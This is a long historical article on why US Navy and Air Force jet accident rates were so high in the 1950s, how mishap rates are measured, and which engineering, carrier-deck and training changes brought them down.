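# Why Military Jets Crashed So Often in the 1950s, What Brought Accident Rates Down, and What Would Carry Over to Battlefield AI

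## How military air accidents are counted, and the record since 1947

Peacetime flying in the armed forces was many times more dangerous in the 1950s than it is now. In 1954, after the Korean War had ended, the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 crew to accidents. Rubel (2010), in *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets*, treats that year as the landmark of a long and dangerous changeover from propeller aircraft to jets. Between 1949, when jets began to reach the fleet in numbers, and 1988, the two services lost almost 12,000 aircraft of all types and more than 8,500 aircrew. Accidents caused the vast majority of the aircraft losses, even though the period included the wars in Korea and Vietnam. In fiscal 2025, which was a bad year, the two services had 14 serious aviation accidents, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*.

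### Accidents per 100,000 flying hours

The American services call an accident outside combat a "mishap", and they follow safety mainly through the accident rate, the number of mishaps for every 100,000 hours flown. The arithmetic is simple. In fiscal 2001 the US Army had 24 serious flight mishaps in 2,067,104 flying hours, an example that comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Military Aviation Safety*, a 2003 report to Congress:

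24 ÷ 2,067,104 × 100,000 = 1.16

A squadron of 12 aircraft, each flying 25 hours a month, flies 3,600 hours a year. At the Army's rate of 1.16, it would have a serious accident about once in 24 years. At a rate of 50, roughly that of American naval aviation in the early 1950s, it would have one about every seven months.

Raw accident counts mislead because the size of the forces and the amount they fly change from year to year. The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and 15 in 2001, a 52-fold fall, but its accident rate fell closer to 27-fold over the same period. Much of the rest of the fall in losses came from flying less. The whole Defense Department had over 2,200 serious mishaps in 1955 and 70 in 1999, but it operated many more aircraft in the 1950s. Counts can also hide a rising accident rate. Air Force Times' *Flight hours plunged during COVID but aircraft mishap rates ticked up* (2021)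 describes a year in which the number of accidents alone would have made the service look safer than it was.

Comparing services by accident counts is also misleading. From 1980 to 2000 the Air Force had 1,002 serious mishaps and the Marine Corps had 376, but the Marine Corps had almost three times the accident rate because it flew far fewer hours.

The Navy used to calculate its accident rates per 10,000 flight hours instead of per 100,000, so an old report may give 5.1 where a modern one gives 51.

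### What makes an accident "serious"

The accident rate that officials usually quote covers only Class A mishaps, the most serious category. An accident is Class A if someone dies or suffers a permanent total disability, if the aircraft is destroyed, or if the damage costs more than a set amount. The Defense Department raised that amount from $500,000 to $1 million in 1989. It was $2 million by fiscal 2014, according to Air Force Magazine, and $2.5 million by 2021.

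Defining Class A accidents by a dollar threshold distorts comparisons between years. Each time the department raises the threshold, some accidents that would have counted the year before no longer do. Between increases, rising prices push more accidents over it. Flying's *Naval Flight Mishaps On The Rise* reports that naval Class A mishaps doubled from 8 in fiscal 2019 to 16 in fiscal 2021, and that the Naval Safety Center, which then collected the Navy's accident reports, attributed part of the increase to more expensive aircraft parts. The threshold also affects comparisons between aircraft, since the same damage can count as a Class A mishap on a new fighter and fall well below that on an old one.

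Under the department's rules, battle damage is not an accident. The flight accident rate also excludes "ground operations" accidents, in which nobody intended to fly, and "flight-related" accidents, in which the aircraft itself has no reportable damage. If a crew member falls to his death from an intact helicopter, for example, the accident is flight-related and the death does not show in the usual published rate. Before 1989 the services counted any accident that happened once the engines were running, a broader definition.

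The services graded accidents differently in the 1950s. The Air Force used the term "major accidents". The Navy graded damage by the repair it required, as the Naval Safety Center's *Aviation3750* (2006) explains: A for an aircraft lost, B for damage needing a major overhaul, C for substantial damage short of that, and D for minor damage. The old A is narrower than today's Class A, and the shared letter makes the two easy to confuse. Today's money test would also make little sense for the aircraft of the time, because most naval types of 1956 cost less than $1 million each and hardly any could have suffered $1 million of damage at the prices of the day.

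The destroyed rate, the number of aircraft destroyed per 100,000 flying hours, is safer for long comparisons because a destroyed aircraft counts as an accident under any definition. Few sources print this rate for the early years, but it can be roughly estimated from other figures. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2006), a short article on a military news site that rounds its figures, gives the Air Force about 1,500 accidents in 1947, about a third of which destroyed the aircraft. The official accident rate that year was 44.22 per 100,000 hours, which implies about 3.4 million flying hours and a destroyed rate of about 15. In 2002, accidents destroyed 19 Air Force aircraft. If the Air Force flew at least two million hours that year, the bottom of its usual range in the preceding two decades, its destroyed rate was below 1.

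The rate of serious accidents fell by a factor of about 30 between 1947 and 2002. The rate of destroyed aircraft fell less, by a factor of at least 15 and perhaps a good deal more. The uncertainty comes mostly from missing data on flying hours.

The services' own tallies do not always agree with each other either. The Congressional Research Service used safety center data to count 376 Marine Corps Class A mishaps for 1980–2000. Three months later, its aviation specialist gave Congress a table, also from the safety centers, that showed only 369 for the longer period 1980–2003 (Bolkcom (2004), in *Statement of Christopher Bolkcom*). Either somebody mislabeled a table or the services had reclassified some cases in the meantime. The gap is tiny compared with the thirtyfold fall in accident rates, but it is a reason not to draw conclusions from small differences between services or between neighboring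 years.

### The record

The Air Force, which became a separate service in 1947, has the clearer accident record. Its rate of serious accidents was 44.22 in 1947, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Plague of Accidents* (2004). The rate first fell below 10 in 1959 and below 2 in 1983. The 1989 rule change came too late to explain these declines. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Summaries for 1945-2005* (2011) includes the service's statistical digest for fiscal 1958, which has a yearly table of flying hours, major accidents, fatal accidents and deaths from 1921 to 1958. The digest also breaks down the major accidents of fiscal 1958 by cause, phase of flight and aircraft model.

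Naval figures for the 1950s come from a mix of official histories and anniversary articles. Naval Safety Command's *The History of the School of Aviation Safety* gives the earliest figures here, for 1945, when naval aviation had 13,201 serious accidents outside combat, a rate of 83.3, with 6,497 aircraft destroyed and 3,171 pilots and aircrew killed. By 1953 the rate was 51.2. Rubel puts the 1954 rate "well above fifty". *1955-1965*, a retrospective on the Navy's safety magazine *Approach*, gives 38.18 for the summer of 1955, when the magazine first appeared. The Naval Safety Center gives 33.48 for 1956, when naval aviation still lost 574 aircraft and 406 lives. According to Dunn's *Six Amazing Years* (2011), the Navy cut its rate of major mishaps by more than half between 1958 and 1963, while flying some of the most challenging new aircraft in its history.

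| Year | US Air Force | US Navy and Marine Corps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | – | 83.3 | Naval Safety Command |
| 1947 | 44.22 | – | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 1953 | – | 51.2 | Naval Safety Command |
| 1955 (July) | – | 38.18 | *1955-1965* |
| 1956 | – | 33.48 | Naval Safety Center |
| 1959 | below 10 | – | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 1975 | – | 7.3 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
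| 1983 | below 2 | – | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 1997 | 1.37 | 1.9 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

*Serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours. Definitions changed over the period.*

In 1956 the naval accident rate was still more than three times the level the Air Force fell below in 1959. It was still 7.3 in 1975, a level the Air Force had reached long before. In 1980 a vice admiral told The Christian Science Monitor (*How US Navy tries to stem air crash rate*) that accidents were still destroying "upward of 100" naval aircraft a year.

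Rubel says the Navy and Air Force rates met in 1988, and uses that date to mark the end of the Navy's transition to jets. Other historians end the transition with the retirement of the last propeller fighter, or with the first carrier jets that could match land-based ones. By the late 1980s the gap had shrunk from dozens of accidents per 100,000 hours to a few, but saying the rates met overstates the change. In 1997 the naval rate was still about 40 percent above the Air Force's, and Bolkcom's table for 1980–2003 gives rates of 1.46 for the Air Force, 2.33 for the Navy and 4.07 for the Marine Corps.

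*The Safest Year* (Mehuron, 1997) shows that the Defense Department's major accident rate for all the services together fell for nearly four decades from fiscal 1958, apart from a brief rise in the mid-1960s.

Jets did not push either service's overall accident rate above its starting point. The Navy's rate was higher in 1945, when it flew propeller aircraft, than in the worst jet years, and the Air Force's rate fell through the late 1940s and 1950s as jets arrived. Jets may well have slowed the fall, since a service-wide average mixes them with trainers, patrol planes and helicopters. Rubel notes that carrier-based combat aircraft had a much higher rate in 1954 than naval aviation as a whole.

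### What the rate leaves out

Accident rates leave out combat losses, but this matters fairly little for the 1950s, because accidents destroyed so many more American naval aircraft than enemies did. A bigger problem is that the rates count all flight hours equally, whether spent in a tanker at altitude or making night landings on a carrier. Rubel quotes a pilot from the Navy's East Coast night-fighter squadron of the early 1950s who remembered that when a detachment left for a carrier, its aircraft were "more or less written off".

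Later figures give a sense of how much the mix of aircraft affects a service's accident rate. Between 1980 and 2000, Air Force fighters averaged 2.55 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, while transport and refueling aircraft averaged 0.44. A service with many transports will therefore look safer than one that mostly flies fighters, even if their crews are equally skilled. An averaging error led the Congressional Research Service to conclude from the same table that combat aircraft (1.68) were barely more dangerous than the rest (1.66). The 1.66 is the plain average of 0.44 for transports and tankers and 2.88 for surveillance aircraft, which gives three surveillance types, including the hard-to-fly U-2, as much weight as the entire transport and tanker fleet. Weighting by hours flown would lower the figure sharply.

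The accident rate also doesn't measure how many people die. Naval aviation lost about seven people for every ten aircraft in 1954, and about five for every ten in 1945. Deaths depend heavily on the cause of the crash. From 1993 to 2002 the Air Force lost 85 aircraft to failures of engines and other systems, with 18 deaths, and 127 aircraft to human error, with 244 deaths. A pilot whose engine quits usually knows it and may have time to eject, while one who flies into a hillside in cloud often has no warning. An air force could therefore cut its accident rate by buying better engines but save few lives, or save many lives by improving its ejection seats without changing its accident rate.

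The accident rate is a rough measure, but it changed too much in the 1950s for definitions or the mix of flying to account for. Naval accidents were already very frequent before jets arrived, so the aircraft cannot be the whole reason the rate was so high. The fall is just as hard to attribute to a single cause. The Naval Safety Center credits new carrier decks, landing aids and standard operating manuals. It also estimates that human error contributed to about 80 percent of mishaps throughout, while the total rate dropped from 33.48 in 1956 to 1.83 in 2006. If only the hardware had improved, and had done nothing to make mistakes less likely, that share should have risen. Knowing which changes lowered the rate, and in what order, would show whether armed forces rushing to adopt another new technology could copy them, or whether the services mostly had to wait for better aircraft.

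## What made the first jets dangerous, and the engineering fixes, 1945–1960

The first jets had faults that propeller pilots had never met, and designers learned about many of them from accidents. Rubel lists equipment that nobody in 1946 knew a fast jet fighter would need, such as ejection seats, duplicate hydraulic systems and automatic damping of unwanted motion. The faults also made one another worse. A pilot who came in too low could not climb away quickly because the engine responded slowly, and often had too little fuel for many more landing attempts.

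### Slow and unreliable engines

A propeller aircraft responds to the throttle almost at once. The propeller pulls harder when the pilot opens the throttle and acts as a brake when the pilot closes it. A jet responds more slowly because its engine has to speed up before it can push harder. The engine compresses air, burns fuel in it, and sends the hot gas through a turbine that drives the compressor. At low speed little air flows through, so the engine can burn only a little extra fuel without overheating the turbine or putting out the flame. It therefore gains speed slowly at first and much faster near full speed.

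In The Brown Shoes' *My First Jet Flight*, a Navy pilot with 1,468 hours in propeller aircraft describes learning, on his first jet flight in January 1952, how slowly a jet engine could gain power. He was flying the F-80, the Air Force's first jet fighter to see wide service, and pulled the throttle to idle before landing, as he would have in a propeller fighter. Halfway through the last turn he was sinking too fast, with the engine below 70 percent of full speed. He pushed the throttle all the way forward, but the engine needed 11 seconds to go from idle to full power. The F-80 hit level ground short of the runway, bounced about 10 feet into the air, and kept flying because the engine reached full power at that moment. On his second approach he kept the engine at 85 percent or more.

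Jet engines took longer to speed up at altitude because the air was thinner but their rotating parts were just as heavy. Bloomer (1950), in *Altitude-Wind-Tunnel Investigation of Operational Characteristics of J47 Turbojet Engine*, tested the F-86 Sabre fighter's engine for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor. The engine took 5.5 seconds to go from 6,000 to its full 7,900 revolutions per minute at 5,000 feet, and 8 seconds at 25,000 feet.

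Opening the throttle quickly could also cause a flameout, in which the fire in the engine goes out. At 35,000 feet Bloomer's engine flamed out after a sudden push of the throttle from 7,400 revolutions per minute, 94 percent of full speed. In restart attempts at that height with one fuel, only three of the eight combustion chambers lit, and the engine would not speed up even in a simulated dive. A different fuel and spark plugs with longer electrodes made restarts possible up to 35,000 feet.

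Most early jet fighters had one engine, so a pilot who could not restart it had to glide. According to Flight Comment (1958), the Canadian air force's safety magazine, such a pilot had to quickly find somewhere to land or abandon the aircraft. In November 1953, a fuel control fault caused the engine of the prototype F-102 interceptor to flame out (This Day in Aviation, *2 November 1953*). The test pilot could not restart it and landed in the desert with the wheels up. He was seriously injured, and the prototype never flew again.

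Engines improved in steps. In Bloomer's tests, an exhaust nozzle that automatically changed size raised the average acceleration from 375 to 500 revolutions per minute per second. A current US civil rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Power or thrust response*, allows an engine 5 seconds to go from flight idle to 95 percent of takeoff thrust, which is still slower than a propeller pilot of 1945 would have expected.

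The first jets were also mechanically unreliable. In 1945 the Army grounded every P-80A (the F-80's original designation) that had one version of its engine. Between March and September 1946, 36 P-80s crashed, giving the type an accident rate more than twice that of any other fighter in regular use, though inexperienced pilots were part of the reason. Ten years later the F-100's engine still suffered compressor stalls, in which the airflow inside the engine breaks down. Its maker could offer only a partial fix, a valve that released excess pressure. Rubel thinks the Navy did not largely overcome its problems with engine response and reliability until the F/A-18 arrived in 1983.

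### Too little fuel to wait

Jets also burned fuel much faster, especially at low altitude. A jet engine of that period moved a small amount of air very fast, which wastes energy unless the aircraft is also moving fast. Jets therefore used the most fuel per mile when flying low and slow, as pilots did when they had to circle an airfield or ship and wait. A wartime P-51 propeller fighter with external tanks could stay up for 4 hours and 45 minutes. The F-80 in the Navy pilot's story, flying without its wingtip tanks, was low on fuel after 45 minutes.

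Planners did not always allow for this. In 1950 Gerald Miller, a future vice admiral, was on the staff of a carrier group off Korea that planned to move 64 Panther jet fighters from a departing carrier to one that had just arrived. Even with both carriers landing one aircraft a minute, recovering all 64 would take 32 minutes, and heavy seas were pitching the flight decks, which forces pilots to break off and try again. The Panthers began to run out of fuel, and because of bad weather at the airfields ashore, the staff had nowhere else to send them. Rubel quotes Miller's recollection that "we broke up those planes in some numbers". Miller blamed the small ships and the straight flight decks as well as the aircraft.

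Squadrons and manufacturers added fuel where they could. In Japan, Air Force officers lengthened the F-80's external tanks to hold 265 gallons instead of 165, which added about an hour of flight. By 1957 the Navy was refueling jets in the air. One method used a "buddy" package, a refueling kit carried by a jet of the same type, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article by Wheeler, a historian and naval reservist. A tanker gave the pilot time to wait for better weather or for the crew to clear the deck.

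### Night and bad weather

Propeller pilots of the 1940s rarely flew at night or in cloud. The Cold War changed that, because bombers carrying nuclear weapons, and the fighters sent to stop them, had to be able to fly in the dark and in bad weather. A pilot's sense of balance soon becomes unreliable without a visible horizon. A steady turn can feel like level flight, and a pilot who trusts the feeling can spiral into the ground. Pilots also cannot judge height by eye over a dark sea. Jet pilots had less time to notice such errors, and often too little fuel to reach better weather.

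The heaviest known losses were in specialist units such as the East Coast night-fighter squadron. Dunn, a vice admiral who had commanded the Naval Safety Center, told an audience at the Pritzker Military Museum and Library that ordinary squadrons did their "night" flying at twilight or under a full moon, because flying at other times interrupted the movie on the hangar deck. This habit kept accidents down in the short run but left crews with little practice flying in real darkness. Cloud was as dangerous as darkness. Dunn also described a formation of Panthers that followed its leader into a mountaintop.

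Better radios and landing aids eventually reduced the danger, but pilots also needed training in instrument flying.

### Faster landings and less time

Jet designers gave their aircraft smaller wings for their weight. A smaller wing has less drag at high speed but must move faster to hold the aircraft up, so jets landed faster. The energy that brakes or cables must absorb rises with the square of the speed. An aircraft landing at 130 knots has about twice the energy it would have at 90 knots, and the early jets were usually heavier too.

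On land, the Air Force used longer, thicker runways and parachutes that opened behind the aircraft after touchdown. In 1951 the Navy began building special jet bases with runways 8,000 feet long. Changing the aircraft was harder. In 1955 the Air Force looked into lowering the landing speed of the F-100C, a later version of the F-100. The manufacturer said the aircraft would need new wings, and the Air Force decided that the benefit did not justify the cost.

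Higher speed also gave pilots less time to make decisions. Two propeller fighters that sight each other head-on at 3 miles, each flying at 300 mph, have 18 seconds before they meet. At 600 mph each, they have 9 seconds. Rubel, a naval aviator, saw that when squadrons moved from a propeller-driven antisubmarine aircraft to a jet, the most senior pilots generally had the most trouble.

Angle-of-attack indicators helped by showing pilots the angle at which the air meets the wing, and so how close the wing is to a stall, when it abruptly loses much of its lift. The safe landing speed changes as a jet burns off fuel, but the safe angle stays nearly the same. A pilot who holds that angle flies at the right speed without having to calculate it.

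### Swept wings

Wings swept back toward the tail delay the sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound. Engineers in all the Allied countries studied German work on swept wings after 1945. The Cougar, the Navy's first swept-wing fighter in the fleet, arrived in late 1952 with wings swept 35 degrees.

A swept wing can stall dangerously at low speed. Air near its surface drifts outward and slows down near the tips, so the tips tend to stall first. Because the tips are the rearmost part of the wing, losing their lift moves the remaining lift forward, which pushes the nose up and deepens the stall. Drag rises steeply at the same time, and the pilot needs full power from an engine that may take several seconds to deliver it. On the F-100 this sudden rise of the nose became known as the "Sabre dance", and 19FortyFive describes it as especially deadly at low altitude, where the pilot has no room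 to dive and regain speed.

Designers responded with slats, which open along the front of the wing and keep the air attached at steeper angles. Some aircraft also used boundary layer control, which adds energy to the slow-moving air next to the wing's surface. By 1957 the Navy was buying a jet trainer with both. These devices made the stall gentler and let aircraft fly more slowly, but pilots still had to keep up their speed on the approach.

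### Inertia coupling and the F-100

The F-100 Super Sabre was the first American fighter that could fly faster than sound in level flight. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *May 25, 1953* notes that the prototype first flew seven months ahead of schedule and broke the sound barrier on that flight. The first F-100s reached a squadron base on September 27, 1954. Fifteen days later, George Welch, the manufacturer's chief test pilot, died in one. According to This Day in Aviation, the aircraft went out of control and broke up during a planned pull-out from a dive at 1.55 times the speed of sound.

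The cause was inertia coupling, a tendency of some fast-rolling aircraft to swing violently nose-up, nose-down or sideways because of how their weight is distributed. The F-100 had thin, short wings and carried most of its weight in a long fuselage, rather like a rod with a weight at each end. If such a rod spins around a line at a slight angle to its length, the two ends fling outward and the rod tries to turn broadside. The same forces act on an aircraft that rolls quickly with its nose a little above its direction of travel.

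Day (1997), in *Coupling Dynamics in Aircraft*, a history by an engineer who worked on the problem, gives the equations. The part that matters most for the sideways swing is:

yaw acceleration = ((Ix − Iy) ÷ Iz) × roll rate × pitch rate

Ix, Iy and Iz measure how strongly the aircraft's mass resists rolling, pitching (nose up or down) and yawing (nose left or right). For the F-100A they were 10,976, 57,100 and 64,975, so the fraction (Ix − Iy)/Iz is −0.71. The fraction would be zero, and this effect would disappear, if Ix and Iy were equal. If the aircraft rolls at 92 degrees a second while its nose pitches at 11 degrees a second, the nose accelerates sideways by about 13 degrees a second every second. The sideways motion in turn adds to the pitching.

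The tail resists all this, as the fin of a weathervane does. But an aircraft swings back and forth at a natural rate after a disturbance, and when the roll rate matches it, the swings grow instead of dying away. Day puts the critical roll rate for the F-100A, in one set of conditions, at 1.6 radians a second, or one full roll in about four seconds. In a test at 0.7 times the speed of sound and 32,000 feet, the aircraft became uncontrollable between three and four seconds after the pilot began an abrupt roll. Its nose swung 26 degrees to the side of its direction of travel, and the downward load exceeded the design limit by 50 percent. The motion died down once the controls were back at neutral.

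Higher speed could make an alarming motion fatal. On one flight of the X-3 research aircraft, pilot Joe Walker made two abrupt rolls, one just below the speed of sound and one just above it. The aircraft swung about as far in both, but only the faster roll produced excessive loads, which peaked at 7 g.

An NACA researcher named Phillips had predicted inertia coupling in 1948, but Day says that engineers regarded his report as an intellectual exercise until the F-100 and X-3 began to behave as it described. The Air Force had also made the F-100 more vulnerable by giving the first 70 production aircraft a shorter fin than the prototype's. According to the Super Sabre Society's *The F-100 Super Sabre*, the Air Force grounded the type after two more crashes in November 1954, one of which killed a senior British officer. By then it had counted six major accidents. Faulty hydraulic pumps in the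 flight controls were also to blame, so inertia coupling did not explain all six.

The fix was a larger vertical tail. Under pressure from the Air Force and NACA, the manufacturer cut the delivery time for a new one from 90 days to 9. From October to December 1954, test pilot Scott Crossfield flew the F-100 with its original tail and with two others, 11.3 and 27.5 percent larger. The largest roughly doubled the plane's resistance to swinging sideways. The final version also had longer wingtips, according to NASA's *F-100 Super Sabre*. The Air Force partly lifted its restrictions in February 1955, and Day reports "little or no" further trouble with inertia coupling in service.

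The new tail fixed inertia coupling, but F-100s kept crashing. By the end of 1961 the Air Force had counted 47 major accidents among the 203 F-100As it had bought, and the active service later counted 85 among its 476 F-100Cs.

Understanding a hazard did not always prevent accidents either. Day's simulator had predicted that the X-2 rocket aircraft would go out of control if flown at too steep an angle above 2.4 times the speed of sound. In September 1956 its pilot flew well past that speed and began a turn back toward the landing site. The aircraft went into inertia coupling and then a spin, and the pilot died.

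### Controls that muscles could not move

The force of the air on a control surface also rises with the square of speed, so at 600 mph it is four times as strong as at 300. At high enough speeds a pilot cannot move the surface by hand. Designers added hydraulic power, first to help the pilot move the surfaces and then to move them on its own. With full hydraulic control the pilot no longer feels the air's resistance through the stick and can easily pull hard enough to break the aircraft, so designers added springs and weights to imitate the feel. Hydraulic systems could also fail, and faulty pumps for the F-80's powered ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, caused several accidents. Later fighters carried a backup hydraulic system.

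Near the speed of sound, pilots could be unable to pull out of a dive even with powered controls. A conventional tail has a fixed front part and a hinged rear part, the elevator, which raises or lowers the nose by changing the airflow over the whole tail. Once shock waves form, the elevator can no longer affect the air ahead of it. Engineers solved this by making the whole tail surface move. The F-86E, which entered service in 1951, had a powered tail of this kind.

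Thin air at high altitude also does less to stop an aircraft from swinging. Engineers therefore fitted dampers, which sense an unwanted swing and move the controls against it faster than a pilot can. In 1955 the Air Force added a yaw damper to the F-100C from the 146th aircraft onward and retrofitted the earlier ones. From the 301st it also added a pitch damper, which cost almost $10,000, about 1.5 percent of the aircraft's price.

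### Ejection seats

A propeller pilot in trouble could usually climb out and jump. At jet speeds the wind pins the pilot in the cockpit, and anyone who gets out may hit the tail. An ejection system throws off the canopy, then fires the seat and pilot clear of the aircraft with an explosive charge. The pilot separates from the seat and comes down by parachute. The P-80B had an ejection seat in 1947.

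Early ejection seats worked best at moderate speed and with plenty of height. Welch's seat fired as the F-100 broke up, too late to save him. George Smith, another test pilot for the manufacturer, bailed out at supersonic speed and survived with severe injuries.

An ejection seat saves the crew but not the aircraft, so it should lower the number of deaths per aircraft lost. The Navy's totals show no such drop, with about seven deaths for every ten aircraft lost in 1954, in 1956, and over the whole period from 1949 to 1988. But these totals include helicopters and patrol planes, many with larger crews and no ejection seats, so the seats may well have saved many jet pilots without changing the average.

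### Carrier decks

An aircraft carrier of 1950 had a straight flight deck. Aircraft landed over the stern and caught one of several cables with a hook, while other aircraft stood parked at the bow. A barrier between the cables and the parked aircraft was meant to stop any that missed. Propeller pilots approached with little power and could add more at once if the landing signal officer, who guided them with hand-held paddles, waved them off. Jet pilots could not add power as quickly. Wheeler writes that some flew the approach a little faster to be safe, then floated over the cables and the barrier into the parked aircraft. Jets also rode low on a nosewheel and could slide under a barrier built for propeller fighters. The Navy added a web barrier that caught their wings and wheels, and later one 21 feet high for larger aircraft. These barriers protected the parked aircraft but often wrecked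 the one that was landing.

The angled deck, a British invention, removed the obstacle. It turned the landing area about 10 degrees away from the ship's centerline, so an aircraft that missed the cables had open sea in front of it. Pilots could approach with more power, which kept the engine turning fast, and if the hook missed, they could open the throttle fully and fly around for another try. This dealt with much of the danger from slow engines without changing the engines. The US Navy tried the idea on a simulated angled deck in May 1952 and began testing a real one on the carrier Antietam in January 1953. According to Wheeler, the reaction was overwhelmingly favorable. The Navy then rebuilt older carriers with angled decks over several years.

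The steam catapult, also British, helped jets take off from carriers. Jets accelerated too slowly to take off from a short deck under their own power, and the older hydraulic catapults worked less well as aircraft grew heavier. A steam catapult uses steam from the ship's boilers to drive pistons along the deck. The Navy announced in April 1952 that it would adopt the design. Tests aboard the carrier Hancock showed that it could launch jets even when the ship was not moving to create wind over the deck.

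The third British idea was the mirror landing system, which largely replaced the signal officer's paddles. A mirror beside the deck reflected a bright light toward the approaching pilot, between two rows of fixed lights. If the reflection appeared level with the rows, the aircraft was on the right path. If it appeared above or below them, the aircraft was too high or too low. Pilots descended at a steady four degrees from 400 feet, starting just over a mile from the ship. At 120 knots, that gave them nearly half a minute to notice and correct an error, and they could keep the power up the whole way down. The mirror also ended the long, low approach to the stern that had made night landings dangerous. By 1957 the Navy was teaching student pilots to use the system.

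These changes made carrier landings safer, but they can't explain the whole fall in the naval accident rate. Dunn pointed out in the Pritzker Military Museum and Library talk that about 80 percent of naval flying was not from carriers. Even if an hour of carrier flying had been five times as dangerous as any other hour, carriers would have accounted for only about 56 percent of naval accidents. Preventing all of those would have cut the 1953 naval rate from 51.2 to about 23, still three times the 1975 rate. The Air Force, which had no carriers, brought its rate below 10 by 1959.

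## Haste, loose training and squadron habits, 1945–1954

Many of the aircraft the Navy lost in the early 1950s were not jets. In a talk at the Pritzker Military Museum and Library, Dunn described an antisubmarine squadron that lost all 22 of its aircraft on one six-month cruise, and a small transport squadron that lost four in six months. Squadrons of both kinds still flew propeller aircraft. The services were introducing new types faster than pilots could learn to fly them, and much of the teaching was by word of mouth.

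### Why the services hurried

In 1945 the Navy had the best propeller aircraft in the world and little reason to want jets. It had ordered American jet engines early in the war, but they burned too much fuel, gave little power at takeoff and often broke down. When Navy planners learned the details of German swept wings, they thought aircraft with such wings would land too fast for a carrier.

The planners changed their minds because the Soviet Union had captured German research too. If the Soviets built a fast jet bomber, a carrier with only propeller fighters might have no defense. Rubel thinks this fear sped up the Navy's jet program while "imposing brutal material and human costs".

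The Navy also faced a threat from the new US Air Force, whose leaders believed that the atomic bomb and the long-range bomber had made naval aviation irrelevant. In April 1949 the secretary of defense, Louis Johnson, canceled the USS United States, a very large carrier meant for jet bombers that could lift the heavy nuclear weapons of the day. That October a group of admirals defied Johnson and criticized the Air Force's B-36 bomber before Congress, an episode known as the "Revolt of the Admirals". The Navy's top officer lost his job over it. In 1951 Congress authorized the Forrestal, the first carrier big enough to handle heavy jets properly, but the Navy still needed a jet that could deliver a nuclear weapon.

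The Navy had shrunk drastically after 1945 and had to expand immediately when the Korean War began in 1950. According to Dunn, one American and one British carrier were the first to help the retreating troops, because Air Force aircraft in Japan lacked the range. The Navy recalled reservists, took ships out of storage and trained more pilots, and the accident rate climbed. The war cannot fully explain the increase, because the rate kept rising after the armistice. *Not Flying by the Book* (Bohn, 2013), a draft paper on how air forces adopted checklists and procedures, gives a rate of 54 for fiscal 1954, up from 51.2 the year before.

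### Production before testing was complete

The Navy hired several manufacturers at once to reduce the chance of ending up with no usable jet. It also ordered some models into series production before test pilots had finished testing them, so squadron pilots discovered many of the remaining faults. The Air Force took a similar risk with the F-100, which reached its first squadrons before engineers had settled the size of its tail.

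Between 1945 and 1959, 22 Navy fighters made their first flights, about one every eight months. Over the next 46 years only five did, about one every nine years. Some of the early designs, such as the Banshee, had long careers, but the Navy soon retired disappointing ones such as the Cutlass and the Tiger.

Even a good design is dangerous when it is new, because pilots are still learning how it handles, mechanics don't yet know what will break, and the manufacturer has not fixed the first faults. The F-8 Crusader, a supersonic fighter that joined the fleet in 1957, had 243.9 accidents per 100,000 hours that year, or one every 410 hours. Bohn points out that many jet pilots would fly that much in less than two years. Hush-Kit's *10 things that sucked about the F-8 Crusader* (2024) quotes the historian Michael Weaver, who puts the 1966 rate at 32.6, less than a seventh of the 1957 figure. The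 Navy had also rebuilt some Crusaders and changed its training by then, so experience with the aircraft accounts for only part of the fall. But most of the first straight-wing jets spent only a few years in the fleet, so their squadrons had little time to get past the dangerous early period before starting over on another type.

### How squadrons trained

Informal training had worked fairly well for propeller aircraft. They all operated in much the same way and landed at similar speeds, so pilots could switch types with little help. Richard Eldridge, who learned to fly in the Navy in 1943 and later spent decades on the Naval Safety Center's staff, remembered safety advice as "gems of instructor wisdom".

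Robert F. Dunn, later a vice admiral, earned his wings in 1953 and then flew the Skyraider, a propeller-driven attack aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Dunn, Robert F., Vice Adm., USN (Ret.)*. He says pilots of the time often checked out in a new aircraft by reading the handbook, finding the cockpit controls while blindfolded, and taking off.

When Dunn joined his first squadron, in California, the operations officer, who ran the flying, asked whether he was ready. Dunn said yes, and the officer told him to take an aircraft and meet him at 5,000 feet over the San Mateo Bridge. Dunn circled there until he saw the officer diving at him out of the sun to test how he handled an attack. Nobody had briefed him on the exercise.

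About a year later Dunn was flying beside his squadron commander in an exercise near Hawaii, under radio silence. The commander signaled the four aircraft to prepare to attack, but he had picked the wrong island. Dunn moved in close and rocked his aircraft to get the commander's attention. When that failed, he broke radio silence to warn him, and the flight went on to the right target. The operations officer, who was also on the flight, had wanted the commander to bomb the wrong island, and afterward he reprimanded Dunn for speaking up.

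Dunn blames such behavior partly on the way the Navy chose squadron commanders. The Pentagon made the appointments, and personal connections could decide them, a practice known as "cousin detailing". A commander and his operations officer set the squadron's standards, and procedures could change when either man left. The training command taught standard methods, but little was standardized elsewhere. Many aviators believed that a pilot who had earned his wings was permanently qualified.

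Safety was usually a side duty for a junior officer who reported to the operations officer, so he would have had to take any complaint about risky flying to the man in charge of the flying.

Maintenance could depend just as heavily on one person. A friend of Dunn's described a chief petty officer named Krupsky, who carried a green notebook in his back pocket and consulted it all day. The squadron would have been in deep trouble without him or the notebook. Spare parts came from a box that the supply officer packed before the cruise, or through a friend who could get them. Dunn says the arrival of jets "overwhelmed the system".

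Night flying tested these habits most harshly. Bohn quotes Gerald O'Rourke, who served in the East Coast night-fighter squadron of the early 1950s. New pilots arrived there with about 400 flying hours, trained only on propeller aircraft. They then met darkness, bad weather and jets all at once, "in an informal, casual manner". The Navy had devoted an entire carrier to night operations by 1945, but after the war it lost much of what it knew about night flying.

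### Technology first, culture later

Rubel argues that naval aviation's culture lagged behind its technology "by more than a decade", and that the result was "a virtual bloodbath". The Navy's first operational jet arrived in 1947, but the Navy did not adopt standard operating manuals for its aircraft until 1961. In the years between, many pilots still flew as if skill and nerve were enough. Naval aviators thought of themselves as daredevils, exceptionally skilled and expendable.

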